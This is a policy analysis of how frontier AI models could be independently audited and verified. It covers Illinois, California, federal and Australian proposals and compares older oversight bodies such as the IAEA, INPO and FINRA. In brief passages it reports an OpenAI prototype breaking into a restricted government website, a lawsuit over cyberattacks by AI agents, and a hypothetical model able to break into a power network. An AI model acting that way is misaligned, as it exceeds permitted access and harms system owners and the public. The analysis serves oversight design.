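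Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify its redactions, as far as secrecy allows. The state receives the same redacted copy, so officials may know little more than the public about what the auditor found.

The audit's main limit is that it checks whether a company followed its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. Suppose a framework promises to ask each new model ten questions about making biological weapons. The auditor can check that the company asked all ten and acted on the answers, but the company has kept its promise even if ten questions are far too few. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which gives it a reason to promise little. The law does not let the auditor or the state hold back a model.

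### California's voluntary verifiers and its auditor register

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for designation and the grounds for suspending it, and must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

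The law does not require developers to hire an IVO, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. An IVO must report to the state every year on its methods and funding, but it does not have to publish its findings about any model. The law gives developers only a modest reason to take part. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that the system passed an audit, but that does not settle the case.

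The idea came from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. It also describes an earlier version that included a dedicated state commission, which the final law does not have.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of AI systems' compliance with California law must register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from assessing their own work and from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company, but the final law lets them start job talks the day after they finish.

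The auditor must state in its report what it could not see, which helps readers, but the report goes to the audited company and nothing requires it to be published. Members of the public can report misconduct by auditors to the state, which can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Neither law penalises a developer whose model an auditor considers dangerous.

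Newsom has since accelerated both laws, so the state may finish its preparations early.

### The FRONTIER Act

Unlike the Illinois law, the federal FRONTIER Act would address whether a company's precautions are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

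The bill has three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish information about new models and report serious incidents. Larger developers must also publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor each year, much as in Illinois. "Very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also retain a licensed IVO, which can see unredacted records at any time. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies are in this top tier.

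A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one, renewable with new evidence. The public would see redacted copies of the yearly compliance audits, but the sponsors' summary does not describe how much of an IVO's assessments would be public.

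The standard the IVO must apply is permissive. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A hypothetical model that brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass easily, because its expected loss is $10 billion a year. A developer could always produce a large estimate of benefits, and its IVO would have to dispute it.

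The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing power.

The penalties differ enormously. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, the largest first fine in Illinois equals about 26 minutes of revenue, and the largest EU fine equals 11 days. An ordinary violation of the FRONTIER Act would cost up to $1 million a day, which such a company could pay indefinitely. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

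### What California's panel and Australia want

A panel of four experts appointed by Newsom proposed more demanding rules for California on 18 November. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel wants the state to require independent testing of models, license the evaluators and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or competence. The state would also consider assigning evaluators to companies. That would resemble the system tested in Gujarat, where researchers assigned auditors by lottery, although the developers would apparently still pay.

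The panel would also let state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers would have to show beforehand that they can switch their models off. A shutdown works for a model on the company's own servers, but no company can recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the state within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days.

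The panel suggests a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund public computing power. This surcharge could work against the panel's other recommendations, because a company that bought more testing than the law required would pay more in surcharges. A levy on revenue or computing power would fit the panel's aims better.

California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic welcomed the panel's interest in independent evaluation. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December.

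Australia's plan is at an earlier stage. It followed an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI prototype broke into a restricted part of a government health statistics website. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

The Australian government wants a new regulator, advised by the Australian AI Safety Institute, to enforce six duties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists them as security controls, risk management, independent evaluation, rapid incident reporting, published safety frameworks and adaptation to updated standards. Ministers promise "significant penalties" but have not said how large they would be, which companies the law would cover, or who would choose the evaluators.

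They also have to decide whether the government could use a company's own incident report against it. A parliamentary committee recommended limiting such use to encourage early disclosure. The limits might have led OpenAI to give its warning sooner, but if they are too broad, a careless company could protect itself by reporting the incident.

### How licensed verifiers would compete

SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both draw on a model that Fathom has spent years developing. In the form it would take under the FRONTIER Act, it works like this:

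1. The government defines the result it wants, such as an acceptably low catastrophic risk, without prescribing the tests.
2. Organisations apply for a licence by showing their methods, expertise and independence.
3. A developer picks one of the licensed verifiers and pays it.
4. The verifier examines the developer's precautions and recommends corrections.
5. The government revokes the licence of a verifier whose judgements prove wrong.

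Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary version, in which companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. Whether the scheme is voluntary or mandatory, one organisation builds the AI, another tests it and a third sets the standard, which is an improvement on a company assessing its own work.

The problem arises at the third step. Suppose four licensed verifiers pass 10%, 20%, 30% and 80% of the unsafe models they check. If the government assigns verifiers by lottery, unsafe models pass 35% of the time on average. If developers know which verifier is most lenient and choose it, unsafe models pass 80% of the time. If 10% of models are unsafe and 95% of safe models pass, a model that passes has a 3.9% chance of being unsafe under the lottery and an 8.6% chance under free choice.

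Adding a fifth, very strict verifier would improve the lottery's average, but it would not change the result under free choice, because nobody would hire it. (The figures are again invented, and some developers would prefer a strict verifier to impress customers or insurers.)

*Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, Fathom's account of a workshop it held in February 2026, predicts that competition will lead to "a race to the top on evaluations". This could happen if the people who rely on a verifier's report choose the verifier, or at least know which verifiers are strict. But a developer that only needs to satisfy a legal requirement has good reason to look for a lenient verifier. Fathom also concedes that the market for verification does not yet exist at scale, partly because developers have shown too little demand for independent checks.

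Its better reply is the fifth step, the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence if its work does not hold up, which Fathom praised when the FRONTIER Act appeared. In the example, removing the mildest verifier would cut the pass rate for unsafe models from 80% to 30%, slightly lower than under the lottery. The bill also gives verifiers a reason to record the problems they find. If a model they assessed turns out to have inadequate precautions, they can keep their licence by showing that they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

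But regulators first have to find the lenient verifier, and waiting for accidents is a poor way to do it. If a verifier passes one unsafe model a year, and each has a 5% chance of causing visible harm, the verifier has a 77% chance of going five years without an incident. Regulators would do better to order random back-checks, as in Gujarat.

The small number of developers makes this problem worse. If five companies divided their work among three verifiers, each verifier would have only one or two clients and would depend heavily on keeping them. A government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if that left only two verifiers in the country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines a different proposal, argues that with only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than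 building a private industry from scratch.

Fathom takes no money from corporations, including AI developers, so it has no obvious financial stake in a lenient market, but it is still advocating its own idea. Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea and has argued for licensed verifiers alongside Fathom's chief executive, later sat on the California panel. That panel suggested that the state might assign evaluators, which would remove much of the competition among them.

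### Objections to a public mandate

Rules take time to write, and California's compulsory register will start more than two years after Newsom signed the law, by which point developers will have replaced today's models. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that it avoids writing technical standards into law. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for licensing organisations whose methods can change as the science does. The Under Secretary would still have only 180 days to write the licensing rules, and would need people who understand current methods in order to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods became obsolete, as the Act would require.

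Such people are scarce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill gives the Under Secretary many jobs, from reviewing incident reports to granting licences, but does little to set up the office that would do them. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) answers that METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio and large security and audit firms already have much of the expertise. But a licence under the bill would require independence from the AI industry, and Apollo, for one, earns fees from developers and wants to sell products for monitoring AI.

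Even capable auditors need standards to measure against. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without them would breed distrust. Her concern about the register is reasonable, because a company could advertise its registration number as a sign of quality. The final law partly addresses her objections by requiring auditors to follow recognised standards where they exist and requiring the state to declare that registration is not an endorsement.

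Politicians could also misuse a power to stop models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who licenses verifiers and would personally decide on emergency orders. A Secretary might suspend a critic's model or ignore a verifier's warning about a company they favor. The bill guards fairly well against politically motivated suspensions. An emergency order must state its reasons and expires automatically, the Secretary must justify it at a hearing if the company requests one, and a federal court can review it. Such orders would also be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, which might rule out a repeat of the improvised export controls on Fable 5. The safeguards against inaction are weaker, because nothing in the sponsors' summary requires the Secretary to act on a verifier's warning or explain a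 refusal.

Fathom itself wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent.

Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies, which is why every American measure here that imposes duties on developers has a size threshold. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) stresses that startups would escape the heavier duties. The middle tier reaches companies with revenue of only $50 million, but only if they have also spent $1 billion on AI, and a company that can raise that much can afford an auditor. Taxpayers or auditors would also bear some of the cost. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that running an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

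The hardest conflict is between the federal and state governments. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on audits, verification or incident reports for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors' summary names the Illinois law as a target. Developers would have one set of rules to follow. But if Congress passed the bill and a later administration left the licensing office unstaffed, Illinois could not bring its audits back. As a partial substitute, the bill would let state attorneys general enforce the federal duties. Even so, Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" when the sponsors circulated a draft in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

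Illinois took a gentler approach and will accept compliance with federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Companies would avoid duplicate audits, and the state's rules would stay in force until Congress passed comparable ones. Virginia has been more cautious still, ordering a study of whether independent verification would work there (DLA Piper, 2026).

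### Enforcement so far

No American audit requirement has taken effect yet, so nobody has violated one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, but the case does not depend on either of the state's new auditor laws. The European Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer or ordered a model off the market in the first four months of its new powers.

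## The features that separate credible bodies from weak ones

The new laws on AI evaluation have almost no track record yet, so the evidence about which features work has to come from older bodies. The table compares seven of them and SAFA on the five questions. An empty cell means nobody has publicly answered that question.

| Body | Who created it? | Who pays? | What can it see? | Who decides? | What follows an adverse finding? |
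|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | States, by treaty | Member states, on a fixed scale | Declared nuclear plants, and more under an Additional Protocol | A board of 35 governments | A report to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto |
| INPO | US electric utilities | Utilities, by number of reactors | Every US nuclear power plant | INPO's staff, under a board of mostly utility executives | Pressure from other executives, dearer insurance, a warning to the NRC |
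| Responsible Care, as first run | A chemical trade association | Member companies | Members' own assessments | Each company, about itself | Possible expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 |
| FINRA | Securities dealers, under a federal law | Brokerage firms, through compulsory fees | Firms' records, and answers from their staff | FINRA panels, with appeals to the SEC and the courts | Fines, bars and expulsion |
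| PCAOB | Congress | Mostly listed companies, through a levy | Audit firms' files and quality controls | A board that the SEC appoints | Discipline of the audit firm |
| Issuer-paid rating agencies | Private owners | The companies they rate | What the issuer shows them | The agency | A lower rating, unless the issuer hires someone else |
| AISI | The British government | UK taxpayers | Models that developers agree to share | British officials, on mostly private terms with developers | No penalty |
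| SAFA, as reported | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | | | | |

Companies fund both strong oversight bodies, such as INPO and FINRA, and weak ones, such as Responsible Care and the rating agencies. A bigger difference is what happens to a company that leaves. A utility that quit INPO would probably lose its insurance, and a brokerage that quit FINRA would lose its business, but a bond issuer can hire another agency that will rate it higher. These eight cases weren't chosen at random, so they cannot prove which feature produced which result, but they can show where a plausible design has failed.

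### One failure, three days before a deadline

Suppose inspectors find a serious failure on Monday. The inspected party insists the inspectors are wrong, and it stands to earn a lot of money by going ahead on Thursday. This example is hypothetical, but the powers and delays are those of the real bodies.

In a hypothetical IAEA case, a country plans to open a plutonium extraction plant on Thursday, and inspectors find a pipe that isn't on the drawings. The director general hears at once and can tell the 35 governments on the Board. The country cannot suppress the finding, but a majority of the Board could delay reporting it to the Security Council, as it did for 15 months over Iran. Only the country's own government can stop the plant from opening on Thursday. The Security Council could order it to close, but the Council took more than 13 years to impose sanctions on North Korea.

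If INPO's inspectors found reactor operators ignoring alarms just before a restart, the utility's chief executive would hear about it and INPO should warn the NRC, but INPO would not tell the plant's neighbours. The utility or the NRC could stop the restart, but INPO could not. At Peach Bottom, the NRC took a week to act on a report of sleeping operators. It could act faster in this case, but only if someone told it promptly.

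For FINRA, the failure is a brokerage firm lying to investors about notes it will sell on Thursday. The firm cannot stop FINRA's staff from telling the SEC, but investors would normally hear nothing until FINRA filed a complaint, which took about two years in Eric Smith's case. FINRA can seek a temporary order against the firm, but its rules allow up to 15 days before a hearing. The SEC can sometimes get an emergency order from a federal court within a day or two, so a prompt call from FINRA to the SEC might protect the investors.

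In SAFA's case, testers find that a model can break into a power company's network, and the developer says their set-up was unrealistic. If SAFA only accredits auditors, perhaps only the auditor and the developer will know about the finding. An unpublished contract would determine whether the developer could suppress it. The developer could postpone the release in minutes, but nobody has said publicly whether SAFA could order it to. The US government, which took Fable 5 off the market, might not find out in time.

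In all four versions, the party that can act fastest is the one that loses money by acting. A rule requiring a pass before release would change this, because an unresolved dispute would then delay the release instead of letting it go ahead. Hassabis proposes such a rule for a later stage. Slow or mistaken evaluations would then be very expensive for developers, so they would need a quick way to appeal.

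### A chain of four steps

An inspection prevents harm only if four things happen. The inspectors get access to the dangerous activity, they detect the problem, they report it to someone who can act, and that person stops the activity in time. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of effective action is

$$P=\text{access}\times\text{detection}\times\text{reporting}\times\text{enforcement}$$

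Suppose a voluntary evaluator gets to see 90% of dangerous models, detects the danger in 70% of those, and reports 90% of what it detects. Developers hold back the model after 10% of the reports. Then

$$0.9\times 0.7\times 0.9\times 0.1\approx 0.06$$

so the evaluator stops about 6 dangerous models in 100. If a law raised enforcement to 80%, it would stop about 45. (These values are invented.)

The result can never be higher than the weakest step. With enforcement at 10%, an evaluator with perfect access, tests and honesty would still stop only 10 dangerous models in 100. Doubling any of the four values would double the result, but detection is already at 70% and cannot double, while enforcement could rise tenfold. A company that spends its whole safety budget on better tests may therefore be improving the step that matters least.

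The older bodies failed at different steps. In Iraq before 1991, inspectors had no routine right to enter the buildings where the secret work took place. Gujarat's auditors could enter the plants and measure the pollution, but they reported false readings. In North Korea, detection and reporting worked despite partial access, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions, and better laboratories would not have changed that.

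The model treats the four values as independent. In practice, a company may show less to an evaluator that can block its products. In the example, raising enforcement to 80% would do more harm than good if it cut access from 90% to below about 11%. A smaller loss of access would be worth accepting. With access at 60%, the evaluator would still stop about 30 in 100 dangerous models, five times as many as before.

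The 6% figure also covers only one inspection. Across ten independent attempts with a 6% chance of success each, at least one would succeed about 46% of the time. But if enforcement fails because nobody has the power to act, it will fail on every attempt.

The formula has two other omissions, which skew its results in opposite directions. It does not count deterrence, though developers who expect an evaluator to stop them may build safer models. It also ignores false alarms, so a regulator that blocked every model would get a perfect score.

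### Compulsory access and the skill to use it

When an organization has a legal duty to admit inspectors, refusing them is a violation. When Iran would not cooperate, the IAEA's Board could declare it a breach. FINRA can bar a member firm's employee from the industry for refusing to answer questions. But a developer that declines to show METR its next model has broken no rule, and outsiders may never learn that METR asked.

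The duty to cooperate doesn't guarantee inspectors access, though. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* reports that Grossi told the IAEA's General Conference in September 2026 that inspectors had done no verification inside Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at Bushehr. He also said the agency had resolved old questions about Syria's nuclear work under the Assad government, and he credited Syria's transparency and cooperation. Syria had owed the agency that cooperation for years, but inspectors got it only after a new government took power.

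INPO has no legal right to enter nuclear power plants, but it has access to every one in the US because the utilities have strong reasons to let it in. Where such reasons exist, the wording of an inspector's powers may not matter much. A company with something to hide has the least reason to grant access, so a legal duty to grant it is most useful against the companies that voluntary access would miss.

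Inspectors also have to understand what they see. The IAEA could challenge North Korea's account because its scientists could date plutonium. Without that skill, the agency would have had to accept what the government said or rely on another country's intelligence service. AI evaluators are in short supply. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) named only six outside organisations then known to be evaluating such risks, though they did not claim the list was complete. They proposed a consortium of developers and evaluators that would decide which tests mattered most and who should do them. This would make better use of scarce evaluators, but developers would then belong to the organisation that assigns the work.

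Australia's planned regulator would get its technical expertise from a separate institute, according to Piper Alderman. Researchers might prefer to work at the institute, where they would not have to become prosecutors. The regulator would still need some experts of its own to judge disputes between the institute and a developer.

An oversight body's skill does little to help outsiders if the body has reasons not to use it. At the rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied, investors relied on the ratings of new securities, not on the monitoring team's better judgements. Hiring better analysts for that team would only have widened the gap between what the agency knew and what it told its customers.

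### When the largest payer stops paying

Members owe the IAEA €439.0 million for 2026, including €172.4 million for safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The largest payer, the United States, has a base rate of 25%. Its share of the safeguards money is slightly higher because richer members make up for discounts to poorer ones. The table compares losing the United States' contribution with losing that of one SAFA founder, assuming SAFA had the same budget and its three founders split it equally.

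| | IAEA scale, 2026 | Three equal funders |
|---|---|---|
| Largest payer's share | 25%, or about €110 million | 33%, or about €146 million |
| Left if it stops paying | About €329 million | About €293 million |
| Increase the others need to fill the gap | One third | One half |
| Payers left | About 180 | 2 |
| Does the missing payer still owe the money? | Yes | Only if a contract requires it |

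The immediate losses are similar. But afterward, either of the two remaining companies could threaten to withdraw half of the funding that was left, which no remaining IAEA member could do.

The IAEA has had to wait for much of the money its members owe it. In June 2026, EU member states told its Board that they were deeply concerned by Grossi's warning that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August (*Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). More than half of the IAEA's members had not paid, including some of the largest contributors. A separate EU statement puts outstanding contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the amount assessed for 2025. A body with three equal funders would lose about the same proportion if one of them withdrew.

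The United States and China account for 45% of the IAEA's budget, and both have paid late. In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, former Australian officials John Carlson and John Tilemann call this "bullying behaviour". They fear that late payment could influence the agency's priorities, and they have a similar worry about voluntary gifts for favoured programmes. They do not name an inspection finding that either practice changed.

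The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects for chemical weapons under a treaty, is in worse trouble. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* adds that the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million share by October and that the OPCW had used up its €8 million reserve. The OPCW planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors had found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons.

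A funder can severely weaken an inspectorate by limiting its funding, without objecting to any of its findings. Stricker (2026) points out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had credited both agencies with advancing US national security.

Savings give an oversight body some protection. According to another EU statement, EU governments support a proposal to raise the IAEA's working capital fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, enough for about a month. FINRA's reserves would last about 16 months. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) goes further and proposes an AI research institute with an irrevocable endowment, so that the donor would have no power over it later. The institute would have about 14 scholars, cost about $12 million a year and need no access to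 companies' models.

If an endowed body spends 4% of its capital each year, Wallsten's institute would need an endowment of $300 million. An evaluator with large computing bills might spend $100 million a year and need $2.5 billion, slightly more than FINRA has in reserve. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably raise that between them. But nobody could take the money back if the evaluator became lazy or incompetent, so an endowed body needs an outside check on the quality of its work.

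### Who can dismiss the inspectors

Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, publicly contradicted the US government over Iraq in 2003. The US later opposed his reappointment but could not persuade enough other governments and eventually gave up. He won a third term in 2005. The US was the agency's largest funder, but it had only one vote on the Board, so it could not remove him on its own.

José Bustani, the OPCW's first director general, had similar protection on paper. In 2002, early in his second term, the United States campaigned to remove him, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have led to inspections there. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his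 job back.

Political scientists have tested whether legal protection makes regulators independent in practice. Martino Maggetti compared 16 West European agencies in 2007 and found that legal protection was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2013) used a narrower measure, whether agency heads tended to leave soon after a change of government, and found that stronger legal protection was associated with more independence. The two results are compatible, since a fixed term makes it harder to remove an inspector who causes trouble, but a determined majority can still do it.

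Some people also act independently without such protection. Zack Pate worked for a board of utility executives and still told one utility's chairman that his plant was badly run. An outsider deciding whether to trust INPO in 1986 could not have known that he would do this. Formal rules help partly because outsiders can read them in advance.

A director's contract also cannot protect the organisation around the director. Wallsten cites the US AI Safety Institute, which the government repurposed in less than two years, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that Oxford University closed in 2024. SAFA's founders could at least give its director a fixed term and allow only board members from outside the industry to end it early. They would give up very little by doing so, and a refusal would suggest that they do not want the director to be independent.

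### The right to publish

Publication lets people outside the system find what its managers missed or ignored. Two professors uncovered the unusual pattern in Nasdaq's prices because the prices were public. In the Hugging Face case, METR was free to say whether OpenAI's redactions mattered, which gave readers some protection even though they couldn't see the missing text.

INPO, the best counterexample to the need for publication, has kept its reports secret for more than 40 years and still seems to have helped make plants safer. But chief executives, an insurer and the NRC all learn enough to act on its findings. If none of the people who know about a failure will act, publication may be the only way to reach someone who will.

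A body can publish a great deal and still leave out the judgement that people want. Carlson and Tilemann count more than 360 public IAEA reports on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. Dünya reports that Aleksey Likhachev, head of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, complained that the agency records attacks on such plants without naming those responsible. Rosatom is not neutral, since Russia controls Zaporizhzhia, but he has described the practice accurately. The agency might lose its access if it named the attacker. An AI evaluator could face a similar choice if a developer allowed it to publish test scores but objected to it calling the model unsafe to release.

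The evaluator could publish its report by default, after giving the developer perhaps ten days to correct errors and identify details that would help an attacker. The developer could then dispute individual lines but not delay the whole report until after the model's release.

### The public backstop

INPO and Responsible Care both asked companies to improve themselves, but only INPO's members were also inspected by a regulator that could close their plants. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explain why such a threat can matter even when the regulator rarely uses it. They recommend that regulators start with persuasion and move up through warnings and fines to suspending or revoking a licence. Most companies will respond to persuasion if they believe that refusing will lead to escalating penalties. INPO held its private meetings under such a threat, whereas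 Responsible Care's members had little to fear if they ignored a request.

Ayres and Braithwaite also describe "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes safety rules that fit its own business and a government agency approves them or sends them back. The company's own compliance staff check that it follows the rules and must report to the agency if managers ignore a breach. Breaking an approved rule is an offence. This uses the company's knowledge without letting it decide alone how strict the rules should be.

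Illinois will have much of this system from 2028, but no official there has to approve a developer's safety framework, so the company can promise too little or change its promises later. Anthropic weakened its own voluntary policy in February 2026. According to Wallsten, it cited competitive pressure when it dropped an unconditional commitment not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards. It now promises to delay only if it leads the field and judges the risk of catastrophe significant. Under enforced self-regulation, Anthropic would have had to convince an agency that the weaker promise was good enough.

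The agency might have agreed too easily. The SEC oversaw NASD throughout the years when dealers kept the gap between Nasdaq's buying and selling prices artificially wide, but it acted only after outsiders had exposed the practice. One explanation comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a weak rule saves each of three companies $100 million and costs each of 300 million people $1. Each company can afford a team of lawyers to defend the rule, but hardly anyone will fight it to save a dollar. At NASD, dealers sat on the committees, while most investors who overpaid by a few cents a share did not know it.

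Stigler wrote about government regulators, so his argument applies to a public backstop as well as to SAFA. Timing may make the problem worse. In 2025 work summarised by Wallsten, Steven Callander described regulating a new industry as a race in which policymakers try to learn enough to act before companies become powerful enough to shape the rules. The White House reportedly told the three developers to agree on standards before the government got further involved. This delay may produce better-informed rules, but it also gives the companies time to build an organisation that later officials will find hard to overrule.

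To counter capture, Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the right to sue when the regulator fails to enforce the law. Companies might win over the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to compete for its place. In AI, such a group would need members with security clearance, because some test results would help an attacker.
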